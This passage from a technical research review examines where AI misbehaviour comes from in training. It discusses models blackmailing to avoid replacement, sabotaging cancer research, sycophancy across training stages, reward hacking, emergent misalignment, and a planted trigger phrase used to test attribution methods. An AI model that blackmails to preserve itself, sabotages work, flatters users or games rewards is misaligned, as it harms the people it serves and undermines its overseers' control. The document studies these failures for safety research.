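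They tested this account by changing the AI's name. In a related scenario, where the AI has a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This fits the third explanation, because safety training would have taught the model how Claude behaves, not how every AI behaves. But the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude. The comparison shows that the effect of safety training depends partly on the name, but it doesn't show where the misbehaviour came from.

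The team then tried to change the model's predictions about how AIs behave. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories in which an AI follows the principles in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. The stories were not specifically about blackmail or situations like those in the tests. After general chat fine-tuning, this model misbehaved significantly less often than one that had not been trained on the stories. In a larger experiment, training on both stories and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

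### Why good stories don't identify a bad source

These experiments are good evidence that text resembling pretraining data can reduce blackmail. To show that stories about hostile AIs caused the blackmail, researchers would need to compare the model with one that had never trained on those stories. Suppose that second model also blackmailed 65% of the time, because it had learned from human characters who will do anything to survive. Stories about principled AIs could still bring the rate down to 19%, even though stories about hostile AIs had not caused the blackmail.

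Changing the chat data also worked. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on conversations in which it advises users facing ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* also reports that chat fine-tuning was effective at giving Gemini 3 Flash new traits. The advice experiment would show that blackmail originated in post-training only if problems always began at the stage where a remedy works.

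The third explanation is that safety training had a gap and pretraining filled it. The evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence that pretraining filled it. Adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to the harmlessness training produced a small but significant improvement, although the model never needed the tools.

Two features of the experiments make the role of pretraining harder to judge. The baseline in the 14-million-token experiment left out the stories and did not replace them with neutral text, so some of the improvement could come from the extra training. The chat data used after the constitution documents came from a production reinforcement learning run, so a Claude model presumably wrote the responses. Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini suggest that such responses can pass on a tendency to blackmail even when the prompts are ordinary, so part of the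 65% may come from the chat data.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller Claude model. The versions trained on constitution documents kept their advantage, and the baseline improved too. The team takes this improvement as evidence against the first two explanations. However, they used only training environments that target harmlessness. The result counts against the idea that harmlessness training encourages blackmail, but it can't rule out the second explanation, because they left out the capability training that might be responsible.

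OpenAI's study of documents about aligned and misaligned AIs came closer to testing capability training, because it included no safety training. During reinforcement learning, the models' scores improved on every chat evaluation except blackmail. This leaves open whether capability training causes blackmail.

The same experiment gives some evidence against the science-fiction account. The copy trained on documents about misaligned AIs blackmailed less often than the copy trained on no such documents of either kind, although the copy trained on documents about aligned AIs blackmailed least. If stories about hostile AIs were the main cause, more of them should have made blackmail more common, unless the model had already learned all it could from such stories in pretraining. The lack of a neutral-text control weakens this comparison too.

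In the missing experiment, researchers would pretrain one model on the usual text and another on the same text with neutral fiction in place of the stories about hostile AIs. They would then give both models identical post-training and measure how often each resorts to blackmail. Running the comparison with and without capability training would also test the second explanation. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues came closest, but it used a much broader filter and models too small for such a test.

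### What SFT accounts for in Gemini

A month after Anthropic's post, Google DeepMind published *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, whose title seems to contradict that post. The team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, applied only the SFT part of post-training, and compared the results with the released models. The tests included ethical dilemmas, harmful requests, a programming task that allows cheating, and 50,000 anonymized prompts from real users. The SFT-only and released models scored very similarly. The team did not expect this and cautions that the finding may not apply to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

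The comparison shows that the later stages changed these scores little. It doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining, and the post credits the two together. One reader asked how the models scored before SFT, and those scores would help separate the two. Another suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be ineffective. In that case, the result would describe one company's training process rather than what reinforcement learning can do.

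Anthropic's account conflicts more directly with the experiments in which Google DeepMind changed only the teacher. The students trained on Gemini's responses and those trained on Olmo's were not equally prone to blackmail, even though their prompts left the same situations uncovered. If a gap in the SFT data simply returned the model to its pretraining habits, the two groups should have been equally prone to it.

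The two accounts may still be compatible. Google DeepMind suspects that Gemini's responses pass on a readiness to play roles, and Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treats the test as a story. A model could learn the plot, in which a threatened AI fights back, from pretraining, while SFT determines how readily it plays the part. Blackmail would then need both stages, like the trait in this section's opening example, and each company would find a large effect from the stage it changed. A direct test would train two base models, one pretrained without stories of hostile AIs, on each of two sets of SFT responses, one set generated by a model that blackmails. Neither company has reported such a test, and their studies used different models and different versions of the blackmail scenario.

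### Sycophancy before and after preference training

Researchers often attribute sycophancy to preference training, reasoning that people tend to favour responses that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three open model families after each training stage. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user objects. Another measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, where 50% is neutral. A third scores advice for social sycophancy, such as emotionally validating the user or avoiding direct guidance.

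| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
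| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT largely establish sycophancy. The table supports this well for social sycophancy, but less clearly for agreement with opinions. They report that Olmo 3 had reached 85% of its final score after SFT, but a neutral model would score 50%. After SFT, Olmo 3 had moved only 68% of the way from that neutral score to its final one. The largest increase after SFT, nearly 12 points, came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which followed preference training.

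Base models may have high rates on the first test because their answers are unstable, not because they defer to users. Skipping a checkpoint can also mislead. Midtraining lowered SmolLM3's rate from 65.9% to 24.5%, and SFT then more than doubled it to 53.4%. Comparing only the pretraining and SFT checkpoints would suggest that SFT reduced sycophancy.

Even if sycophancy jumps during SFT, preference training could still be a cause. Other language models wrote much of the SFT data, and the data could have passed on sycophancy that those models learned in their own preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence.

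They also scored the training data with a sycophancy vector. SFT and preference examples had similar average scores in two of the three families, but the models trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were SFT datasets. This is weaker evidence than the tests of behaviour. DPO learns from the difference between two responses, so the average score of its data is a poor measure of its effect, and the preferred responses scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families. The highest-scoring datasets also contained many words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the vector may partly measure a cheerful tone.

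Blank, Ying and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Olmo 3 7B. In their tests, the rate at which it abandoned correct answers rose by 20 points during DPO, while Yang and colleagues measured a rise of only three points. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the conflict. Blank's team used challenges such as "Are you sure?", while Yang's team used four increasingly forceful rebuttals, the last of which cites sources. DPO may make the model more likely to give in to mild pressure without much changing its response to strong pressure, to which it already gave in 60% of the time.

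In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied human preference data and counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction. Yang's opinion and social tests don't make this distinction, so some of the increase they recorded during SFT may be appropriate support. In three public datasets, preferred responses were only slightly more agreeable than rejected ones, and the difference was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The pattern varied widely. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, voters on the Chatbot Arena website favoured the more agreeable response by 23 points, while raters in another dataset slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

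This is consistent with Yang and colleagues' view that human preferences are a weak general explanation, but it doesn't show that SFT is the source. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found another possible source in the instructions given to LLM judges. When they trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning, inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher with judges told to reward values such as supportiveness and empathy than with judges told to play those values down. However, they had deliberately picked values likely to encourage sycophancy, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased it and sometimes reduced it.

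Placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 finished models. This was the largest effect measured, and it required no training. A sycophancy rate measured in a deployed assistant can therefore partly reflect the prompt, so researchers need to hold the prompt constant when they compare training stages.

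## Attributing traits learned from a model's own outputs in reinforcement learning

SFT and DPO usually start from a fixed dataset, so researchers can delete some examples and train again. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its examples as it trains, and each rollout slightly changes the weights that produce the next ones. If researchers delete one rollout and repeat the run, the model soon generates different text, so the two runs' datasets differ by more than the deleted rollout. The deletion may also make no difference, because the model can generate a similar rollout a few steps later and earn the same reward.

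OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that a model learned through reinforcement learning. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI later noticed that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The team then compared rollouts that mentioned goblins or gremlins with rollouts for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the rollouts that mentioned them.

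Training applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Goblins also appeared in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, and OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded rollouts become fine-tuning data. The useful finding was the reward, which could not have been identified from a ranked list of rollouts alone. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so we don't know how much each step helped.

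### How a rollout changes the weights

Most experiments on attribution in reinforcement learning use one of two algorithms. In each round of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the model generates a batch of rollouts, trains on them for several steps and then discards them. A second network estimates the expected reward, and a rollout's advantage is roughly its reward minus that estimate.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the second network. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of each one is

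$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Leaving aside the devices that keep updates small, both algorithms move the weights in the direction

$$\sum_i \hat A_i\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x).$$

Reinforcement learning makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A flattering response that gets a lower reward than the others in its group therefore tends to make the model less flattering. An LLM judge that searches the rollouts for flattery will pick out some rollouts that made the model less flattering.

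The effects of responses in a GRPO group also depend on each other. If four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, their advantages are about 1.7, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6. Removing the first response cancels the effect of the other three as well, because their rewards then all equal the group average.

### The reward, the prompt and the starting model

Rewarding bad outputs in a narrow domain can make a model misaligned more broadly. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3-mini with graders that rewarded either insecure code or bad answers about health, law or car maintenance. As training went on, the models became more misaligned on unrelated questions. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so the team suggests that training drew on a representation of misalignment the model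 already had.

The starting model also mattered in reinforcement learning, where a version of o3-mini without safety training became substantially more misaligned than the ordinary version. Wang and colleagues saw no such gap with SFT, and they suggest that the starting model matters more when it generates its own training data. However, they ran the SFT experiments on GPT-4o, so differences between GPT-4o and o3-mini could also explain the contrast.

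Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, isolated the effect of the starting model more cleanly, although they measured arithmetic rather than a trait. They took two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly after midtraining began, and trained both on the same saved rollouts with the same random rewards. With rollouts from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model's accuracy rose by 0.6 percentage points on average and the later model's by 4.5. With rollouts from the later checkpoint, the earlier model gained 2.9 points and the later model 13.7. The rollouts and rewards were the same for both models in each comparison, so they can't explain these gaps.

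*Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the reason, and one explanation is that Qwen had already trained on the test problems. *Echo Chamber* (2025) also found signs of the starting model's influence. In small models with known pretraining data, reinforcement learning amplified one of the styles in the pretraining mix and suppressed the others.

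The prompt can change what a model learns from a reward. In *Shallow Beliefs*, "inoculation prompting", in which the training prompt permits the hack, reduced the misalignment that followed reward hacking. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* describes a method in which the model responds to a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on that response as if the prompt had permitted misbehaviour. This prevented models from learning several bad habits, including sycophancy.

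A rollout that looks harmless can still teach a model a bad habit. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* reports that a model became more likely to hack even though training reinforced only honest solutions. The reasoning that led to those solutions contained more discussion of hacking than usual. A filter that checks only whether a rollout ends in a hack would not remove any of these rollouts.

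Researchers can avoid part of the problem by attributing a behaviour to prompts, which form a fixed dataset. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) compares the update that a training prompt would cause with the update that would improve performance on a test question. It estimates these updates without generating new rollouts from the current model for every prompt. The paper uses this comparison to choose useful training problems, but the same score could rank prompts by their effect on a trait.

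### Scoring rollouts within one round

Within a single PPO round, the rollouts are fixed. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, used this to adapt TracIn, which compares gradients along the path of training. They score a training record $z$ by

$$I(z)=\sum_j \nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta_j,z),$$

where the sum covers the round's training steps that used the record, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the objective that PPO tries to increase. A positive score means that training on the record raised $f$. In language models, a record is a prompt with its whole response. In games and robot simulations, it is a single action.

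To find the records that helped the model earn more reward, they set

$$f(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

with the average taken over the rollouts from the start of the round. This has the same form as the judge-weighted query that Paulo and colleagues used for misalignment. Replacing the advantage with a judge's score for a trait, relative to the average for the prompt, would turn the method into a search for rollouts that promoted the trait.

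In simple navigation games, the most harmful records tended to have badly wrong advantage estimates. Some were poor moves that the second network had mistaken for good ones. Hu and colleagues also tracked how a simulated car learned to slow down when close behind another vehicle. Early in training, the top records were mostly good outcomes from slowing down or bad outcomes from doing something else, whatever the traffic. Later, the top records came from situations similar to the one being studied. Near the end, most scores were close to zero and the ranking was largely noise. The change between the early and later records resembles the shift from shared wording to shared meaning in language models, but it happened during the training of one small network.

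The team then dropped records with negative scores in every round. This matched the performance of standard PPO in 20–67% fewer rounds, while dropping records at random did worse than standard PPO. They tried several removal fractions for each task and reported the best, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than a developer should expect.

These scores do not show what would have happened if a given record had been left out of training. A response can have little effect on the current update but make the model try something in the next round that earns a high reward. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no clear counterfactual meaning, mainly because it ignores such effects on later rollouts.

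### Following a rollout through later rounds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, extend the calculation across rounds. They begin with a leave-one-out definition. If a training step in round $k$ uses a record $z$, its effect is

$$\text{RL-LOO}(z)=f(\tilde\theta_T)-f(\theta_T),$$

where $\theta_T$ is the final model and $\tilde\theta_T$ is the model that results from skipping $z$ in that one step and continuing, with the changed model writing all the later rollouts.

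RL-IF approximates this without rerunning the training. Let $\delta_j$ be the estimated change in the weights after step $j$ of a round, and $\delta_0$ the change at the start of that round. Skipping $z$ first changes the weights by

$$\frac{\eta}{b}\,\nabla\ell(z),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $b$ the batch size and $\ell$ the PPO loss. In each later round, the change develops according to

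$$\delta_j=B\,\delta_0+A\,\delta_{j-1},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are matrices that differ from step to step.

The matrix $A$ describes the optimisation effect, which also occurs in training on fixed data. It equals $I-\frac{\eta}{b}H$, where $H$ is the Hessian summed over the batch.

The matrix $B$ describes the sampling effect, which exists only because the model writes its own data:

$$B=-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_x \nabla\ell(x)\,\nabla\log P(x)^\top.$$

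Here $P(x)$ is the probability, at the start of the round, that the model writes rollout $x$. The product $\nabla\log P(x)^\top \delta_0$ estimates how much more or less likely that rollout has become, and the formula strengthens or weakens the rollout's update to match. In the round that contains $z$, this term is zero because the model has already written the rollouts.

A one-parameter example shows how much the sampling effect could matter. Suppose each round has one training step and $A=0.9$. With no sampling effect, an initial change shrinks to 35% of its size after ten rounds. If $B=0.2$, each round multiplies the change by 1.1, and after ten rounds it is 2.6 times its original size. A rewarded habit could reinforce itself in this way, since a model that mentions goblins slightly more often produces more samples in which those mentions are rewarded.

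### How accurate RL-IF is

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the simulated robots Ant and HalfCheetah. They removed random subsets of the data, retrained for two rounds with new rollouts, and compared the results with the method's predictions using the linear datamodeling score. They averaged the results of 32 retraining runs for each of 100 subsets.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
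| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.192 | 0.218 |

RL-IF did better than TracIn, but its correlation of about 0.2 is still low. Including the sampling effect made almost no difference. That effect had little chance to appear in this test because, with only two rounds, removing a record can change the model's rollouts only once.

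On FrozenLake, a small navigation game, the sampling effect did seem to matter. The correlation between the predicted and measured effects of removing single records was 0.69 for the full method, 0.46 with the optimisation effect alone and 0.54 for TracIn. The last two figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so their order is uncertain. Liu and colleagues point to FrozenLake's higher learning rate and flatter loss as reasons sampling mattered more there. They also prove that the error from ignoring sampling grows slowly with the number of rounds if the learning rate falls in proportion to one over the number of rounds since the removal. In the one-parameter example, where the factors stay constant, the error grows quickly.

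The only language experiment used GPT-Neo 2.7B and a reward for avoiding toxic text. The team scored the records, removed the most harmful ones and trained again. This reduced toxicity to a given level more than three times as fast as standard PPO, with toxicity measured by a different classifier from the one that gave the reward. The experiment shows that the filter was useful, but it did not compare individual scores with the measured effects of removal.

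Gains from filtering can also vary between experiments. In a test with the same language model, Hu and colleagues' one-round method cut total running time to about a quarter, but in Liu and colleagues' runs it learned only slightly faster than standard PPO.

### A planted trigger with a known cause

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested whether attribution can find the rollouts that taught a language model a behaviour. His evaluation, BehaviorTrace, uses a planted behaviour whose source is known. He taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to produce the made-up word "QZXBT" when a prompt contained "frobnitz".

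The model was first trained with SFT on ten examples of this association, since it would not have discovered the word by itself. It was then trained for 1,000 steps of GRPO with four responses per prompt. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the rollouts could earn a bonus reward of 8 if they contained the word. An attribution method should find the rollouts that received the bonus. Across three runs that differed only in random seed, the trained models produced the word for 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts.

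Nautiyal checked the cause by retraining in an earlier, closely matched set-up, where the bonus applied throughout training. Leaving out the boosted rollouts lowered the rate by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs, while leaving out the same number of other rollouts did not change it. Each test prompt counts for five points, so the smallest drop is only three prompts, but the difference appeared in all three runs. In one run the model still produced the word about 65% of the time without the boosted rollouts, so the SFT examples also contributed.

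#### Gradient size and the steps that trained the model

The first test gave all the rollouts in a training step the same score, based on the step's total gradient. If the number of boosted rollouts is $n$, the table shows what share of the top $n$ in each ranking had received the bonus:

| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the behaviour's gradient | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
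| A version of TRAK | 39.9% | 38.4% | 41.5% |
| TracIn | 40.2% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
| Size of the gradient alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |
| Best possible with one score per step | 58.2% | 57.2% | 55.1% |

All the methods did at least four times as well as chance. But ranking by gradient size, which uses no information about the behaviour, beat every targeted method in two of the three runs.

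GRPO's formula explains this result. When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group has no effect. The bonus created differences within groups, so steps with boosted rollouts tended to have larger gradients. The methods were mostly detecting which steps changed the model. When Nautiyal looked only at early steps with a non-zero gradient, every method scored within about three points of chance. Even a perfect ranking could have beaten chance by only about 11 points, because boosted and ordinary rollouts in the same step had the same score.

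#### Fluency and unstable results for single rollouts

To distinguish rollouts within a step, Nautiyal calculated a separate gradient for each one. The training logs did not include the original text, so he generated new responses with the checkpoint from step 100. He then measured how often a method ranked a response with the planted word above a response from the same group without it, where 0.5 is chance.

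By that step, 82–93% of the responses contained the word, so a response without it was unusual for the model. Ranking responses by fluency (the average log-probability of their tokens) did at least as well as every gradient method on the same responses. In the third run, fluency scored 0.724, gradient size 0.721 and the best targeted method 0.669. A method could therefore seem to find the behaviour by favouring text the model was likely to write anyway.

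After he adjusted for fluency, the results were:

| Ranking | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the gradient | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

Size was informative in the first run, direction in the second, and both in the third. Nautiyal had decided in advance to count a run as a success only if direction beat both chance and size, with a sufficiently narrow margin of error. No run met that standard. When he generated another set of responses from the second run's checkpoint, the score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from chance. A confidence interval from one set of responses therefore understates the uncertainty.

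This part of the study also measures resemblance more than cause. The newly written responses were not used to train the model, and a response counted as correct if it contained the word. A method that found these responses perfectly might still fail to identify the rollouts that had taught the model the word.

#### The signal in the trigger tokens

In all three runs, Nautiyal compared the gradient for just the planted word's tokens with two versions of the query. The cosine similarities were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30 when he built the query from places where the word occurred in the model's own responses, but −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11 when he put the word at the start of an artificial reply. A query built in the wrong context can therefore miss the behaviour or even point away from it.

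The signal probably disappears in whole responses because the word makes up only a few of their tokens. Scoring short spans of text could help with behaviours of this kind. But gradients for the same rare word in similar contexts should align, so this result is close to word matching and does not show that the method could find a cause that looks different from its effect.

### What the planted trigger can show about broad traits

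BehaviorTrace is strongest as a warning about false positives. GRPO gives no weight to groups with equal rewards, so gradient size will partly reflect which steps trained the model, whatever behaviour a researcher is tracing. Any study can easily add a ranking by gradient size as a comparison. Fluency is also likely to be a problem for traits that already appear in most responses when researchers study them.

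The negative result is harder to generalize. Nautiyal tested one small model, one algorithm and a single invented word, and applied the fluency adjustment to only one targeted method. A trait such as sycophancy could be harder to trace because thousands of rollouts might each contribute a little. It could also be easier to detect in the gradient of a whole response, because it affects the reasoning, tone and conclusion instead of a few tokens.

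Finding the planted word also requires no attribution method, because a text search for "QZXBT", combined with the reward log, recovers nearly all the boosted rollouts. Attribution would be more useful for a trait like the misalignment Wang and colleagues produced, where rewarding bad car advice changes answers about unrelated subjects.

### Why successful filtering does not prove correct attribution

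Developers can use these scores to improve training even if the scores identify causes poorly. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, compare each rollout's gradient in PPO with the gradient from a validation set of preferred, worked-out solutions. They discard rollouts whose gradients point away from the validation gradient and give more weight to those that align best with it. On five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the method beat the alternatives by a statistically significant margin in 36 of 45 settings. The smallest model answered 46.1% of grade-school maths problems correctly, compared with 40.3% under standard PPO.

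Discarding half the rollouts at random did worse, so training on less data does not explain the gain. However, the scores also bring information from the worked solutions into reinforcement learning, which standard PPO and random removal do not. The filter could work by favouring rollouts that resemble those solutions. This fits Shu and colleagues' finding that correct answers with flawed reasoning were more common among the rollouts the filter rejected.

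The experiments did not check the scores by leaving out particular rollouts and measuring the effect. They also did not include a ranking by gradient size as a comparison, which matters because the score is a dot product and large gradients can dominate it. The experiments are good evidence that the filter improves reasoning, but a developer could not use them to conclude that a rejected rollout had caused a particular error.

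### A test for a broad trait

A convincing test would start with a trait that reinforcement learning is known to produce, such as broad misalignment after rewards for bad advice on one subject. Researchers would measure the trait on unrelated prompts and save the text, reward and random seed of every rollout, along with enough checkpoints to restart training from any round. They would then score rollouts from early in the run, using a query built from judged answers to the unrelated prompts.

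Next, they would restart training just before that part and set the advantages of the top-scoring rollouts to zero. In GRPO, this is better than deleting the rollouts, because the other responses in each group keep their original advantages. One set of runs would reuse the original later rollouts, which isolates the optimisation effect. In another set, the changed model would generate new rollouts, so the result would also include the sampling effect. Each set needs several random seeds, since Nautiyal's three runs with identical settings ranged from 40% to 100%.

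For comparison, the researchers would zero the same number of randomly chosen rollouts from the same steps, with similar advantages. Other comparisons would zero the rollouts with the largest gradients, the most fluent ones, and those that a judge rated highest for the trait. If zeroing the top-scoring rollouts weakened the trait more than all of these, the attribution method would have found rollouts contributing to the trait that simpler rankings missed.

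The trait might still return, because the model could write similar rollouts later and earn the same rewards. The researchers would then need to apply the same selection in every later round, which would test the effect of a kind of rollout rather than of particular rollouts. They would also need separate runs that change the reward, the training prompt or the starting model. If changing the reward removed the trait but zeroing selected rollouts did not, a developer would do better to fix the reward than to keep searching the rollouts.
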